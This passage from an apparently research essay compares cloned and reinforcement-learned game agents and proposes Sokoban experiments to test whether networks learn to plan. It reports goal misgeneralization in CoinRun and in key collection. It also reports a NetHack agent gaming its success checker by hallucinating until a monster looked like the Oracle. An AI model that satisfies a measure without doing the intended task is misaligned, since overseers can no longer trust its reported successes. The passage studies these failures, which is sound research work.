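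The rewards were correct, but getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor one over the other. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

A policy cloned from a person who wanted the coin could also learn to run to the end of the level. But like other clones that act on the wrong cue, it may not be good at getting there. It might copy only the rhythm of the person's jumps and fall into the first unfamiliar pit.

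In another experiment, agents collected keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When keys were plentiful and chests were scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need, as if keys were an end rather than a means to the reward. Krueger, one of the researchers, had worried that clones might acquire instrumental goals of this sort, but here they arose without any imitation.

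An agent can also get its reward without achieving what its designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment in which an RL agent had to find the Oracle, a character deep in the NetHack dungeon. The agent had a surprising success rate of 40 percent because it had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which makes the player's character hallucinate, so that nearby monsters change their appearance at every step. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted the task as complete.

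The CoinRun agent would have missed the reward even by the designers' own measure, whereas the NetHack agent satisfied the measure without doing what the designers intended. A policy cloned from someone who walked to the Oracle would be unlikely to find a shortcut like the NetHack agent's, because the cloning loss contains no information about the reward for eating mold.

### Giving both kinds of network the same planning tests

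These comparisons mostly report scores and success rates, and they change more than the training signal:

| Comparison | The same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack, Piterbarg and colleagues | Network designs and computing time | RL runs added the policy's own play to the recordings |
| NetHack, Cupiał and colleagues | Starting weights and available skills | A larger model's games, or the policy's own |
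| Object search, *PIRLNav* | Network and RL stage | Who or what gave the demonstrations |
| Object search, SPOC and PoliFormer | Benchmark | Networks, data and amount of experience |
| Card game and street directions, Chu and colleagues | Starting weights | Example answers, or the model's own attempts |
| Chess, Miłosz and colleagues | Network | RL began from the finished clone |

Sokoban would be a good place to separate these influences, because researchers already know what planning looks like inside an RL agent there. An experiment could train six copies of the DRC, the network from those studies, from the same random starting weights and on the same levels:

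1. **RL agent.** It learns from reward, as in the original studies.
2. **Clone of the RL agent.** It learns from the first network's games, so the actions are the same but there is no reward.
3. **Clone of a solver.** The expert searches for a short solution to every level.
4. **Clone of a playback script.** The script starts with all the boxes on their targets, pulls them away in randomly chosen directions, and records its moves. Played in reverse, the recording solves the level. The script never compares two routes.
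5. **Clone of a simple rule.** The expert always pushes the nearest box toward the nearest target and often gets stuck.
6. **Clone of a random player.** This is the control.

The playback script is the most informative expert because its clone gets only the board as input and has to work out where the boxes should go. The script should keep moving in each direction for several squares and leave out loops, or its solutions would be too erratic to predict.

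Each clone should also have a second version trained with DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the clone reaches. This version would learn from its own mistakes, as an RL agent does, but without a reward. The solver and the simple rule can label any board, but the playback script has stored moves only for the boards on its own route, so it would have to generate many more levels instead. Where possible, the researchers should compare networks at points in training when they solve the same share of levels, because a weak clone might otherwise fail the tests just because it plays badly. Several runs with different starting weights would show how much the results depend on chance.

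The tests, mostly taken from the Sokoban studies, would go from weak evidence to strong:

- **Waiting.** See whether thinking steps help the network solve more levels.
- **Probes.** Read later moves from the network's memory, with the raw board and an untrained network for comparison.
- **Redirection.** Write a single planned step into the memory on trap levels, with random changes as a control, and see whether the rest of the route adapts.
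- **Rival routes.** Look for two routes in memory at once, then disable the signals that erase failed routes or suppress the weaker one. A network that depends on search should begin to choose impossible or conflicting routes.
- **Objective.** Edit the memory so that a target seems to be on another square. If the network represents what its plans are for, its routes should lead to the new square and its behavior should follow.

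The clone of the simple rule might well pass the probe test, because a rule makes future moves predictable. Only the last three tests can distinguish moves the network planned from moves that are merely predictable, and the test of rival routes is the most direct test for search.

The views described in this literature lead to different expectations about which networks will search:

| Network | If good prediction can require search | If a clone searches only when its expert did | If search requires reward |
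|---|---|---|---|
| RL agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clone of the RL agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clone of the solver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clone of the playback script | Yes | No | No |
| Clone of the simple rule | No | No | No |
| Clone of the random player | No | No | No |

The first column follows Krueger and Hubinger et al. It assumes that search is the most compact way to predict the moves in Sokoban, which isn't certain. Cohen and Hutter could also accept a "yes" in that column if the search only served to predict the expert's moves.

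A further test could separate them by limiting the solver's search to ten pushes, training the clone on levels solvable within that limit, and then giving it longer levels. Krueger's argument suggests that the clone may plan past the limit. If the recordings also include long levels on which the solver gives up, a faithful clone should give up on them too. A clone that solved those levels would be pursuing the puzzle's goal further than its expert did, even though its training data showed the expert stopping.

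The DAgger versions would help explain a negative result. If a plain clone of the solver doesn't search but its DAgger version does, the plain clone failed to search because it lacked experience of its own mistakes. Lack of reward wouldn't explain the difference, since neither version received one.
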